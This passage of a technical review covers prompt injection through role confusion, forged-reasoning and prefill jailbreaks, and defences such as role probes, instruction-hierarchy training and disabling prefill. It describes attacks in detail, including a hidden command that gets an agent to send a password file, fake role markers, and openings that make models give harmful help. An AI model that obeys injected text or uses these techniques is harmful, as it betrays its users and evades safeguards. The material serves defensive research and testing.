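| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Testing only the user's side would have shown almost no difference between the two models. When both sides are tested, the fine-tuned model seems to have learned to refuse whenever the sentence appears, regardless of who wrote it. Some refusals are understandable, since a system prompt that contradicts itself is an odd input, but the fine-tuned model barely distinguishes the roles, while the original did to some extent.

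Remembered patterns also cause problems for ordinary users. Ye and colleagues point out that a model watching for suspicious uploads has to treat every upload with suspicion, including those the user really asked for.

### How a role probe works

While a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the token from these numbers. Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict the token's role.

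Real conversations would make poor training data because text with user markers nearly always sounds like a user, and the probe could learn either the markers or the style. So the researchers took 250 passages of web text for each model and made five versions of each passage, one with the markers of each role: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the words were the same in all five, the probe could only learn how the markers affect the activations. The researchers also added random filler where necessary so that a token's position wouldn't reveal its role.

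For a token t with activations hₜ, the probe computes

P(role = r | hₜ) = exp(wᵣ · hₜ + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · hₜ + bₛ),

where training sets the weights w and the constants b, and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role "Userness". They accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, a kind of text it hadn't trained on.

They first tried the probes on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers. The probe had only learned the effect of markers, so the reasoning's style must have affected the activations in much the same way as a marker does, and it outweighed the markers when the two disagreed.

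The researchers then tested four models on 200 conversations: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Messages written by users had a Userness of 84% to almost 100% inside user markers. The same messages still scored 76% to 88% inside tool markers, and their score for the tool role never exceeded 20%. Assistant replies inside tool markers kept 85% to 98% of their probability on the assistant role.

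At least in gpt-oss-20b, a text's score for the system role depends more on its position than its style. A correctly marked system prompt at token 100 scored about 5%, while unmarked text at the start scored close to 100%.

There's some disagreement about what such probes detect. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) trained probes on four open-weight models that identified labels for the source of a text with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. But control tests, including one that reworded the label and kept the source the same, ruled out that the probes were detecting an abstract representation of the source. A probe's score could therefore reflect cues that usually go with a role. For a defender, what the probe detects matters less than whether its score predicts what the agent does.

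### From a probe's score to a stolen file

Ye and colleagues tested this on an agent built on gpt-oss-20b that could run shell commands. They asked it to summarise a Wikipedia page in which they had hidden a command to send a file of passwords to an outside server. They placed the same command in 212 templates. Some templates attributed it to the user, some to a tool, and others gave no role.

In 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the command had the lowest Userness and 70% when it had the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. So a plain statement about who is speaking can change how the model represents the text that follows.

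Templates that mention the user might be better attacks for some other reason, so the researchers ran a logistic regression that accounts for the role each template declares. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01, so a Userness 10 points higher went with about 1.8 times the odds of success. Role confusion therefore likely explains much of the result. This isn't proof, because a template's wording could affect Userness and the agent's compliance separately, and the experiment covers only one fairly small model.

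The same confusion can occur without an attacker. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. A travel assistant that did this could write an approval for a booking and then act on it as if the user had given it.

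### Forged reasoning

The reasoning role is useful for attackers to imitate because a model normally relies on its own conclusions. Ye and colleagues created an attack that adds a passage written in the style of the target model's reasoning and concluding that the request is allowed.

They tested it on 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models from 2025. The models complied with no more than 4% of the plain requests. With forged reasoning added, the average compliance rate rose to 60%. The three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52% of these requests, while o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models complied with more than 80%. In an agent test with 100 web pages, a fake user command alone succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, except against gpt-oss-20b (26%). Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

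Most of the forged passages' effect came from their style rather than their arguments. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%). When the researchers had another model rewrite each passage in ordinary language while keeping its argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with large drops on every model tested.

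The probe results fit this explanation. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages scored 79% for the reasoning role, higher than the model's genuine reasoning (68%). The rewritten passages scored 29%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% for the lowest scores to 90% for the highest.

Ye and colleagues report that by June 2026 the leading closed models mostly resisted forged reasoning. The models seemed to detect it because its style differed from that of their own reasoning, so a closer imitation might still work. A model that learns to treat reasoning as possibly forged may also start to treat its own that way.

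### Does style matter more than reserved tokens?

These results seem hard to reconcile with Zhan and colleagues' finding that reserved tokens had a large effect on three of their four model families. If style overrides markers, we would not expect the encoding of a marker to matter so much.

Ye and colleagues put genuine markers around a whole passage and found that they did little to change how the model represents user-like text inside. Zhan and colleagues instead left the attacker's text alone and changed how a fake marker directly in front of it reached the model. A distant tool marker may have little influence while a new marker right before the attacker's instruction has a lot.

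| | Ye and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5, Seed-OSS-36B, Qwen3-8B |
| What changed | Genuine markers around the text | Token ids of fake markers within the text |
| What they measured | Probe scores, plus completed attacks on gpt-oss-20b | Calls to the attacker's tool |
| Main result | User-like text stays 76% to 88% "user" inside tool markers | Reserved ids add 39 to 66 points on three families and 8 or less on Qwen3-8B |

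Qwen3 is the only model family in both experiments, and the results agree there, since the text also accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B. But the findings would conflict if either were treated as a rule for all models. For example, plain role labels worked well on gpt-oss-20b but succeeded at most 8% of the time against GLM-4.5.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of content and structure more directly. They gave a model a conversation, picked a short snippet from it, and asked whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result. In one version, they packed several real messages into one without adding fake markers, so only the content pointed to the wrong role. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text and added fake markers, so the content gave no clue about the role.

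Fake markers misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but content hardly ever did. Content misled GPT-5.4 more often than fake markers did. The results depended somewhat on how the researchers worded the question, so they don't measure exactly how much weight a model gives each cue. They do show that the balance varies between models, so a test has to include both cues.

### Why a model can learn the wrong rule

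A simple rule reliably identifies who is speaking: find the most recent reserved marker and read the role name after it. This works as long as the software never turns outside text into reserved tokens. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer (the type of network behind these models) with only two layers can follow this rule. The same network can also follow two worse rules, and the researchers worked out which attacks would make each rule fail.

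| Rule for finding the role | Normal conversation | User-like content in tool output | Fake markers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Correct | Misled | Correct | Misled |
| Use the latest marker, real or fake | Correct | Correct | Misled | Misled |
| Use the latest real marker | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

All three rules get normal conversations right, so normal conversations give training little reason to prefer the last one. The construction makes this precise for the two marker rules. When the network looks for a role name, it gives each token a score that includes the term

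n + s(real) + η × s(fake),

where n is 1 for a user or tool role name, s(real) and s(fake) measure whether a real or fake marker comes just before the token, and η is between 0 and 1. The reliable rule has η = 0, and the rule that accepts fake markers has η = 1. But without fake markers in the training data, s(fake) is always zero, so changing η has no effect on any output. Nothing in such training pushes η towards 0. The proof doesn't establish which rule a real model will learn.

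To see what happens in training, the researchers trained a toy network first on mostly unmarked text and then on normal conversations with real markers. It judged who was speaking by content, so fake markers alone had no effect. They then trained it to resist misleading content. It learned to do this but began to follow fake markers, and the attack that combined misleading content with fake markers still worked.

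Something similar happened when the researchers tested whether a real model, Qwen3.5-27B, could tell who sent a message. They fine-tuned one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist fake markers, then tested both on attacks held out of training.

| Correct answers | Before | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
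| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that resistance to one kind of cue doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. But it comes from small, targeted fine-tuning on a narrow question, and broader training could do better.

### What the training remedies change

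Developers have tried to teach models the right boundary with new training data, and have also changed how the input represents roles.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. The training examples contain instructions from roles of different rank, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked role when they conflict. The input format stays the same. This training improves resistance to the attacks in standard tests, but the GPT-3.5 experiment suggests that the model may learn to recognise the attacks. Ye and colleagues also cite later studies that swapped instructions between roles and found that the output often didn't change.

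**StruQ** (short for structured queries) puts the developer's instruction and the untrusted data into separate parts of a fixed format. Its training examples include instructions hidden in the data, and the model learns to answer as if they weren't there. **SecAlign** uses preference training for the same purpose. Each training example pairs an answer to the real instruction with an answer to the injected one, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. **Meta SecAlign** applies this method to Meta's Llama models, with a separate role for untrusted input, and makes the weights public.

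Wang and colleagues acknowledge StruQ's excellent results against various attacks but raise the same objection as they do to the instruction hierarchy. If injected instructions only ever appear in the data, good results can't show whether the model recognises the data or the attack. The objection seems to apply to SecAlign too, because its training pairs also put injected instructions only in the data. Anyone planning to rely on one of these models should first test it with swapped roles and fake markers, especially as published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

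To see what a model would learn, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or an instruction. For instance, if the system prompt asks the model to classify a question and the user sends one, the model should classify it and not answer it. None of the examples contained an attack. The researchers then tested the model as a password checker, using attacks from two online games in which players try to trick a model.

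Fine-tuning raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 10% to 90% on one set and from 0% to 86% on another, but only from 4% to 33% on the remaining two. This was partly because the model had learned to treat certain types of task as instructions. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the two weakest results rose from 33% to 96% and 72%.

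The improved model also used another shortcut, giving special weight to whatever came first. In a simple test, it resisted every attack when the system prompt began with the password rule, but fewer than half when a few general sentences came before the rule. Resistance fell similarly when the researchers inserted blank tokens, or when they left the text alone and changed only the position ids, the numbers that represent each token's place in the sequence. This shows that distance from the start was enough to cause the failure.

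This matters for real system prompts, which often open with a paragraph about tone and company values. The position result from Ye and colleagues is consistent with this. The travel company can easily move the rule about asking before spending money to the top of the system prompt, but it should test whether this helps with its own model.

**Position ids.** More examples can fix each shortcut as it turns up, but Wang and colleagues expected new ones to keep appearing. They wanted every token to carry a stronger sign of its role, so they left a gap in the position ids. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets

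k + 1 + d,

and the rest continue from there. They used d = 512 for Llama-3-8B and d = 256 for Gemma-2-9b. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted after training on the original examples.

| Attack set | Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
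| Tensor Trust, prompt extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped a lot against extraction and less against hijacking, where both models still failed at least half the time. It had little effect on ordinary inputs. Llama answered 96% to 97% of normal password checks correctly with the gap and 98% without it. Giving the markers' own vectors extra training barely helped. These results come from small models with only a system and a user role, so it's unclear how well the method would work for an agent with tools.

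**Role embeddings** add a learned vector for the role to the representation of every token, so a token in the middle of a long web page carries the same label as one next to the marker. Other researchers have proposed separate streams for different roles. According to Edelman and colleagues, the papers on role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams all report better resistance to prompt injection, but none of them tests fake markers. That's a significant omission, because a label on every token should defeat fake markers in particular.

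All of these remedies require training the model, and those that change position ids or embeddings also require changes to the software that runs it. Customers of a hosted API can only test what the provider gives them.

### Results on models from 2026

Edelman and colleagues tested several closed models with attacks that combine fake markers and user-like content. For each model, they picked more than a hundred random pairs of user task and attacker task from AgentDojo's office tasks. As a control, they had the real user ask for the attacker's task after the user task was done. They then put the same request in tool output, inside a forged conversation. The ratio of the two success rates shows how close the forged user's authority is to the real user's.

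The researchers also built a simpler test, in which the attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the user's. The last column shows how often the injected task succeeded in this test.

| Model | Real user asks | Injected in tool output | Ratio | Simpler test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% | 100% |
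| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 72.5% |

Opus 5's 29.7% is high relative to what a real user achieves, because Opus 5 had the lowest success rate in the control. The ratio above 100% is within the margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant model in the simpler test but barely resisted on AgentDojo, so resistance in one setting is weak evidence of resistance in another.

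These scores differ from standard AgentDojo scores because the researchers let the attacker insert text without escaping any characters. This helps the attacker, although fake markers still reached the models as subwords. With AgentDojo's default output format (YAML), the attack didn't work against Opus 5, but its ratio against GPT-5.4 was still 86.6%. With JSON output and escaped line breaks and quotation marks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. The format of tool output can therefore stop a particular attack, but a company shouldn't rely on it to stop other attacks.

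Attacks succeeded less often in other tests. Ye and colleagues mention a May 2026 paper in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4. They note that the leading laboratories now evaluate new models, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, mainly against attacks that adapt. Such an evaluation is harder to pass by remembering attacks, but a single overall success rate still doesn't show which cue the model follows.

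### Can the model or a probe report the confusion?

The software records the true role of every message, so it only needs to find out which role the model has assigned. The easiest way is to ask the model. Edelman and colleagues quoted parts of earlier messages to Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B and asked whether the user had sent them. Both models attributed parts of every injected tool output to someone other than the tool, and never did this with clean outputs.

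An attacker can defeat this check in production. When the researchers added an instruction to attribute everything to the tool, the check caught none of the injections on Gemma and only 25% on Qwen. The extra questions also take a lot of computation. But neither problem matters much in a test where the defender writes all the injections, so the check is a useful diagnostic for customers who can't see a model's activations.

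Anyone running an open-weight model can use a role probe. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on fake conversations made of random tokens, with normal markers and no attacks. The probes flag a tool output if any token in it looks too much like text from outside a tool message. They caught more than 99% of the injections that had misled the model, with no false alarms in the test data. The instruction to lie didn't help the attacker.

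The probe's training method seems to matter a great deal. Probes that followed the recipe from Ye and colleagues did clearly worse in the same comparison, even after the researchers picked the best of more than 100 versions for each model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also adapted that recipe, using scores for the system role, and reports AUROC values from 0.631 to 0.822 on a Qwen and a Gemma model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This test was exploratory and used a different setup, so it doesn't contradict the better result, but a probe still needs to be tested on the model it will be used with before anyone relies on it. A role probe also can't catch an injection that persuades the model without imitating another role.

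### A test for your own agent

The most informative test uses the same request in each role and adds one cue at a time. For the travel assistant, it could go like this:

1. Choose about twenty actions that the agent performs readily for a user and that code can verify, such as saving a hotel to a list or changing a check-in date. Include some that don't resemble a typical attack, so that the model can't succeed by remembering attacks.
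2. Have the real user ask for each action after an ordinary task, and record how often the agent does it. This is the control.
3. Put the same request in a hotel page in five versions: neutral wording, wording typical of a user, a plain label that attributes it to the user, neutral wording with fake markers, and typical wording with fake markers.
4. Where the interface allows it, put the request in the system prompt and in an earlier assistant reply as well. Also add a sentence that lifts a harmless restriction, once in the system prompt and once in the user's message.
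5. Run every version many times and in the exact format that production uses for tool output.

For each version in the hotel page, calculate

R = success rate when injected / success rate when the real user asks.

For example, suppose an agent saves a hotel for 90% of user requests and 9% of injections, so R is 10%. If it makes a risky payment for 10% of user requests and 5% of injections, R is 50%. The payment has the lower attack success rate, but the agent is much worse at telling the attacker from the user with payments. The attack success rate still matters because it shows how often damage would occur.

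| Result | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording in the hotel page already works | The agent follows orders in tool output whoever seems to give them | Limit what the agent can do after it reads outside text |
| Only wording typical of a user, or a label, works | The model infers the role from content | Don't rely on role markers alone; add approval outside the model |
| Fake markers make neutral wording work | The model follows structure, or the markers reach it as reserved tokens | Check the token ids, then repeat the test |
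| Each cue fails alone but the combination works | The model gives some weight to both | Treat the combined result as the agent's true resistance |
| The agent refuses the real user too | The model may be avoiding the action itself | Choose another action; this one says little about roles |
| The agent acts for the user and refuses every injected version | It probably recognises the role in these cases | Try unfamiliar actions and new wording |

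Another check is to have the developer and the user each lift a restriction with the same sentence. If the agent refuses equally often in both cases, the model is probably reacting to the sentence itself rather than to who is speaking.

With 100 attempts, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. A reviewer who can post on many hotel pages could exploit an agent that fails 3% of the time, so the booking tool should still require approval through the company's own interface and never through text the model reads.

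## Control who writes the start of the reply

An attacker who writes the first words of an agent's reply can make it misbehave, even if the agent never mistakes outside text, such as a hotel review, for a message from its user. The attacker's words appear in the assistant's own message, after a genuine role marker, and the model continues them as if it had generated them. Which defences help depends on how the attacker inserted the words.

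### Three routes to a forced opening

A user, the writer of a web page, or anyone else whose text reaches the model can ask it to begin its reply with a certain sentence. This works only if the model complies, so its training has a chance to stop the attack. An attacker with a copy of the model can also search for a string that makes it comply. The best-known method, GCG, adds odd-looking text to a harmful request and adjusts that text to make an agreeing opening as likely as possible. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists published success rates for GCG between 23.7% and 88% on the same model, Llama-2-7B.

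**Prefill.** An API caller can write the start of the reply directly if the interface allows it. In Anthropic's API for Claude, when the last message in a request has the assistant role, models that support prefill continue from exactly where that message stops. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this for skipping preambles, enforcing formats such as JSON or XML, and keeping a character consistent in role-play. For example, the travel company could supply an opening bracket, and the model would most likely continue with a list of hotels instead of a friendly introduction. But the same interface also lets a caller supply a sentence agreeing to a harmful request. Users of a finished product can't prefill replies unless the company's server accepts assistant messages from the browser.

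The operator of a self-hosted open-weight model can start its reply with any text, and can also fine-tune the model or edit its weights to remove refusals, so blocking prefill alone wouldn't achieve much.

A web page's author is limited to the first route, though a forged assistant turn in tool output can have a similar effect.

### Why the opening decides so much

To get the chance that a model complies with a harmful request x, we can add up the product of the two factors, opening and remainder, over all possible openings a:

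P(compliance | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) × P(compliance | x, a).

Safety training can lower the total chance that the model complies by making it less likely to start its reply with agreement, or less likely to comply even after it has agreed. These two changes look almost the same in an ordinary test. The numbers in the table below are invented, and for simplicity the model never complies after starting with a refusal.

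| Illustrative model | Opens with agreement | Complies after agreeing | Complies in an ordinary test | Complies after a forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 80% | 90% | 72% | 90% |
| Training changed only the opening | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Training changed the rest too | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |

With a forced opening, one of the two trained models fails as often as a model without any safety training. A developer who sent each trained model 1,000 harmful requests without a forced opening would probably call both safe, because the first would fail about nine times and the other about once.

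Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real models resembled the middle row, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then prefilled refusals on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training, to test how much such phrases achieve alone. With a short apology and "I cannot" prefilled, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. So training can make a model look safe just by teaching it a few opening words.

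They then checked whether training had in fact done this. They took harmful answers y and, at each position k, compared the trained model's prediction of the next token with the base model's:

D_KL(π_trained(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer has begun, the trained model continues it much as the base model would. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of the harmful answers, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

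They argue that ordinary training gives the model no reason to learn anything deeper. People who write example refusals naturally refuse from the first word, rather than starting to help and then stopping. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful continuation that training would need to penalise. Fake role markers pose a similar problem, since normal conversations don't contain them either.

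Shallow training also helps explain why fine-tuning removes safeguards so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens of its replies changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

### Tests on newer models

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have had time to respond. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers. Its 179 requests were all clearly harmful and mostly concerned weapons of mass destruction. It used 23 kinds of opening, with five variants of each. A freely available model with its refusals removed wrote most of these openings. Two other models judged the replies without seeing the forced openings, and a reply counted only if both found it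 seriously harmful. As a control, the researchers sent every request 115 times without prefill.

Against six large recent models, the most effective single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was more resistant, but an attacker who could try all the openings still got harmful help from it on 75% of requests, and from nearly all the others on close to 100%. Not all of this is due to prefill, because DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests in the control. Larger models within a family were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

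The kind of opening made a big difference, as these averages over the six models show:

| Kind of opening | Requests on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a system message or policy | 73.7% |
| Made-up scholarly reference on the topic | 67.5% |
| Start of a set of instructions to continue | 67.3% |
| Agreement that names the request | 47.1% |
| General agreement | 19.6% |

General agreement is probably the first thing a defender would think of testing, and it would have missed most of the problem.

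Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that tiny changes in a prefill's format can affect whether an attack succeeds. They tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 100 harmful requests with three prefills: a sentence of agreement, the same sentence with a colon and a line break, and a version that looked like a title. At least one of the three prefills succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma, 90% for Llama and 99% for Qwen. On Qwen, the plain sentence succeeded 61% of the time, and adding the colon and line break raised this to 98%. Qwen was the least likely of the three models to comply without an attack, so a low compliance rate in an ordinary test is weak evidence of resistance to prefill.

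The word "sockpuppetting" in Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's title comes from the fake accounts people use to agree with themselves online. The paper's original title applied it to plain prefilling. The revised version uses it only for a prefill that includes an optimised string, like GCG's but placed inside the assistant's message. The strongest version of this attack succeeded on 71 of 100 requests against Llama and beat GCG by up to 64 points. Much of the gap on Llama and Gemma disappeared when both methods aimed for the same agreeing sentence. The optimised attack took about 119 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, while the whole experiment with three simple openings took about seven. They sensibly conclude that defenders should worry more about the simple openings.

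### What reasoning changes

A model that reasons before it answers can be attacked at the start of its reasoning or the start of its final answer, and one may be much better protected than the other. When Struppek and colleagues forced the start of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, they succeeded on only 25% of requests, even with every opening text available. The model usually went on to explain why the request wasn't allowed. When they left the reasoning empty and forced the start of the final answer instead, they succeeded on at least 99% of requests.

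Skipping the reasoning made the model less capable. Its score on a maths test, normally 96.2%, fell by 10 to 54 points, depending on the opening. An attacker who wants facts may not mind this loss, and one opening mostly avoided it. That opening imitated the model's usual safety analysis but concluded that the request was fine. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the maths score by only 4.8 points. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models trust text written in the style of their own reasoning.

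On several other models, the harmful content appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the final answer was a refusal. A company that checks only final answers would count these responses as successes for its safety training, even though anyone who can read the reasoning gets the harmful content.

These success rates show how often the models stop refusing, which isn't quite the same as how much they would help a competent criminal. Automated judges decided what counted as harmful, nobody verified that the instructions would work, and the requests were fairly general.

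### Where in the reply refusal is lost

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied the internals of small models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B, to find out why a forced opening works. A short agreeing prefill lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

A linear probe scored how harmful each request was from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Harmful requests that the model answered under attack scored 0.975, harmful requests that it refused without an attack scored 0.966, and harmless requests scored 0.055. The prefill can't change this score, because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens. So the activations represented a request as harmful even when the model went on to answer it.

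Kwon then added the activation pattern for harm back in at different points of the reply, with the prefill still in place.

| Where Kwon restored the harm signal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| First position only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |

The "first half" ends only about seven tokens after the prefill, because the whole stretch consists of the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Part of the effect also comes from disruption alone. In a similar run, the harm signal restored refusal in 48% of cases, and random changes of the same size restored it in 14%.

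Copying the model's whole state worked better. Kwon measured the average difference between the model's activations when it refuses and when it is under attack, and added that difference in the first half. On requests not used in the measurement, refusals rose from about zero to 74%, while a random change restored no refusals. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. On a second model, Phi-3-mini, the method restored 69% of refusals.

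A further experiment tested whether the prefill switches off a safety mechanism or just gives the model a text to continue. Kwon prevented the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill, which raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention was removed from other parts of the prompt, the refusal rate was 1%. In the base model, which has no safety training to switch off, blocking attention to the prefill lowered the share of harmful replies from 64% to 25%. The prefill therefore seems to work mostly through the model's general tendency to continue the text it is given, as the formula above would suggest. If so, training against forced openings has to work against a tendency the model relies on for all its other writing.

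Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The attack also worked on larger models, though less completely. A model with 7 billion parameters still refused 24% of harmful requests, and one with 14 billion refused 15%. Cutting attention to the prefill didn't clearly restore refusals in the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Turn prefill off

The most direct defence for a hosted model is to reject any request that ends with an assistant message, as Anthropic now does. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for an agent framework, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefill on any of these services. Anthropic's *migration guide* confirms that Claude Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, returns an error for prefill.

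Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that vLLM and several hosted providers still offer prefill. The travel company can test its own provider by sending a request that ends with a half-finished sentence from the assistant. The provider may return an error, continue the sentence, or treat it as a finished message and start a new one. It's worth testing every route to the model, including gateways and backup providers, because a single route that still accepts prefill undoes the protection. A company that serves an open-weight model to its own customers has to add its own rule against prefill.

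Even with prefill off, a caller can invent an earlier assistant message that agrees to the attacker's demand, then add a user message asking the model to continue. Software can also do this by accident. When a conversation ends with an assistant message and the model doesn't support prefill, Agno adds a user message so that the request goes through. This helps agents, whose conversations can end this way without an attack, but it also turns a rejected prefill into an accepted past reply. That's probably weaker than a true prefill, because the model starts a new message and has another chance to refuse.

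Anthropic does protect the model's reasoning more strictly. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, the API checks whether anything before a block of Fable 5.1's reasoning has changed. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, it returns an error if it has. Ordinary assistant messages have to come from a source the company trusts, so its server should store them and never accept them from the browser.

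Anthropic recommends replacing old prefills with instructions in the system prompt. But if part of a prefill came from the user, such as a name or the first line of a letter, moving that text to the system prompt would give it the developer's authority.

### Use a schema for the format

Developers who used prefill to get JSON can use structured outputs instead. The reply has to match a schema the developer supplies, which lists the fields and each field's type. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* gives the example of extracting a customer's name, email address and choice of plan from a message. Structured outputs are more reliable than prefilling an opening bracket, which affects only how the reply starts.

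A schema controls the form of the reply but doesn't check whether the content is right. If a hotel review persuades the agent to recommend a particular hotel, the recommendation will still be valid JSON. A schema can also create a problem similar to a forced opening. If the only fields are a hotel and a price, the model may have no valid way to report that it found nothing suitable or that the page looked suspicious. The travel company should include a field for declining and another for questions, and its software should treat both as normal results. The schema must also come from the company's server, since a user who can edit it can remove those fields.

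### Train the model to recover

None of this helps once someone else has the weights, so the model needs to have learned to stop after a bad start. Qi and colleagues proposed training on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, and they report that this often improves resistance. Some models already do this. Gemma-7B, the most resistant model in Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's tests, often repeated the agreeing sentence and then refused.

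Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, used this idea as one part of a broader defence. Their main target is abliteration, a weight edit that finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing and removes it. Their training also includes the term

−log P(refusal | x, π), averaged over harmful requests x,

where π is an agreeing opening. Lowering this term makes a refusal more likely after the opening. They drew π from a pool of 86 openings in different styles and formats, and picked a new one for each request at every step so that the model couldn't just memorise one sentence. The test openings were different from those in training.

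The table shows the average compliance score when the attacker uses prefill. A classifier rates how far each reply complies with a harmful request, on a scale from 0 to 1. ReFAT, ART and LAT are earlier defences.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Average over eight models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | 0.339 |
| INSEP | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| INSEP without the prefill term | 0.062 | not reported |
| ART | 0.302 | 0.286 |
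| ReFAT | 0.528 | 0.503 |
| LAT | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The prefill term accounts for about half of INSEP's improvement on Qwen2.5-7B. But training on harmful openings isn't enough by itself. ART also trains on them, yet it made this model more vulnerable than it was with no defence. Adding the prefill term to ReFAT cut its score from 0.532 to 0.199, which is still worse than having no defence.

LAT has the lowest harm scores, but partly because it damages the model, so comparing defences on harm alone would wrongly favour it. Its replies on Qwen2.5-7B were more often incoherent or evasive, and on Llama-3.2-1B it refused 86% of harmless test requests. INSEP did much less damage, though it still refused about 22% of harmless requests on Phi-4.

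Another approach changes the order of training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged training with ordinary preference training on three models and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with staged training, which also improved resistance to prefill. This is encouraging because the effect extends well beyond the start of the reply.

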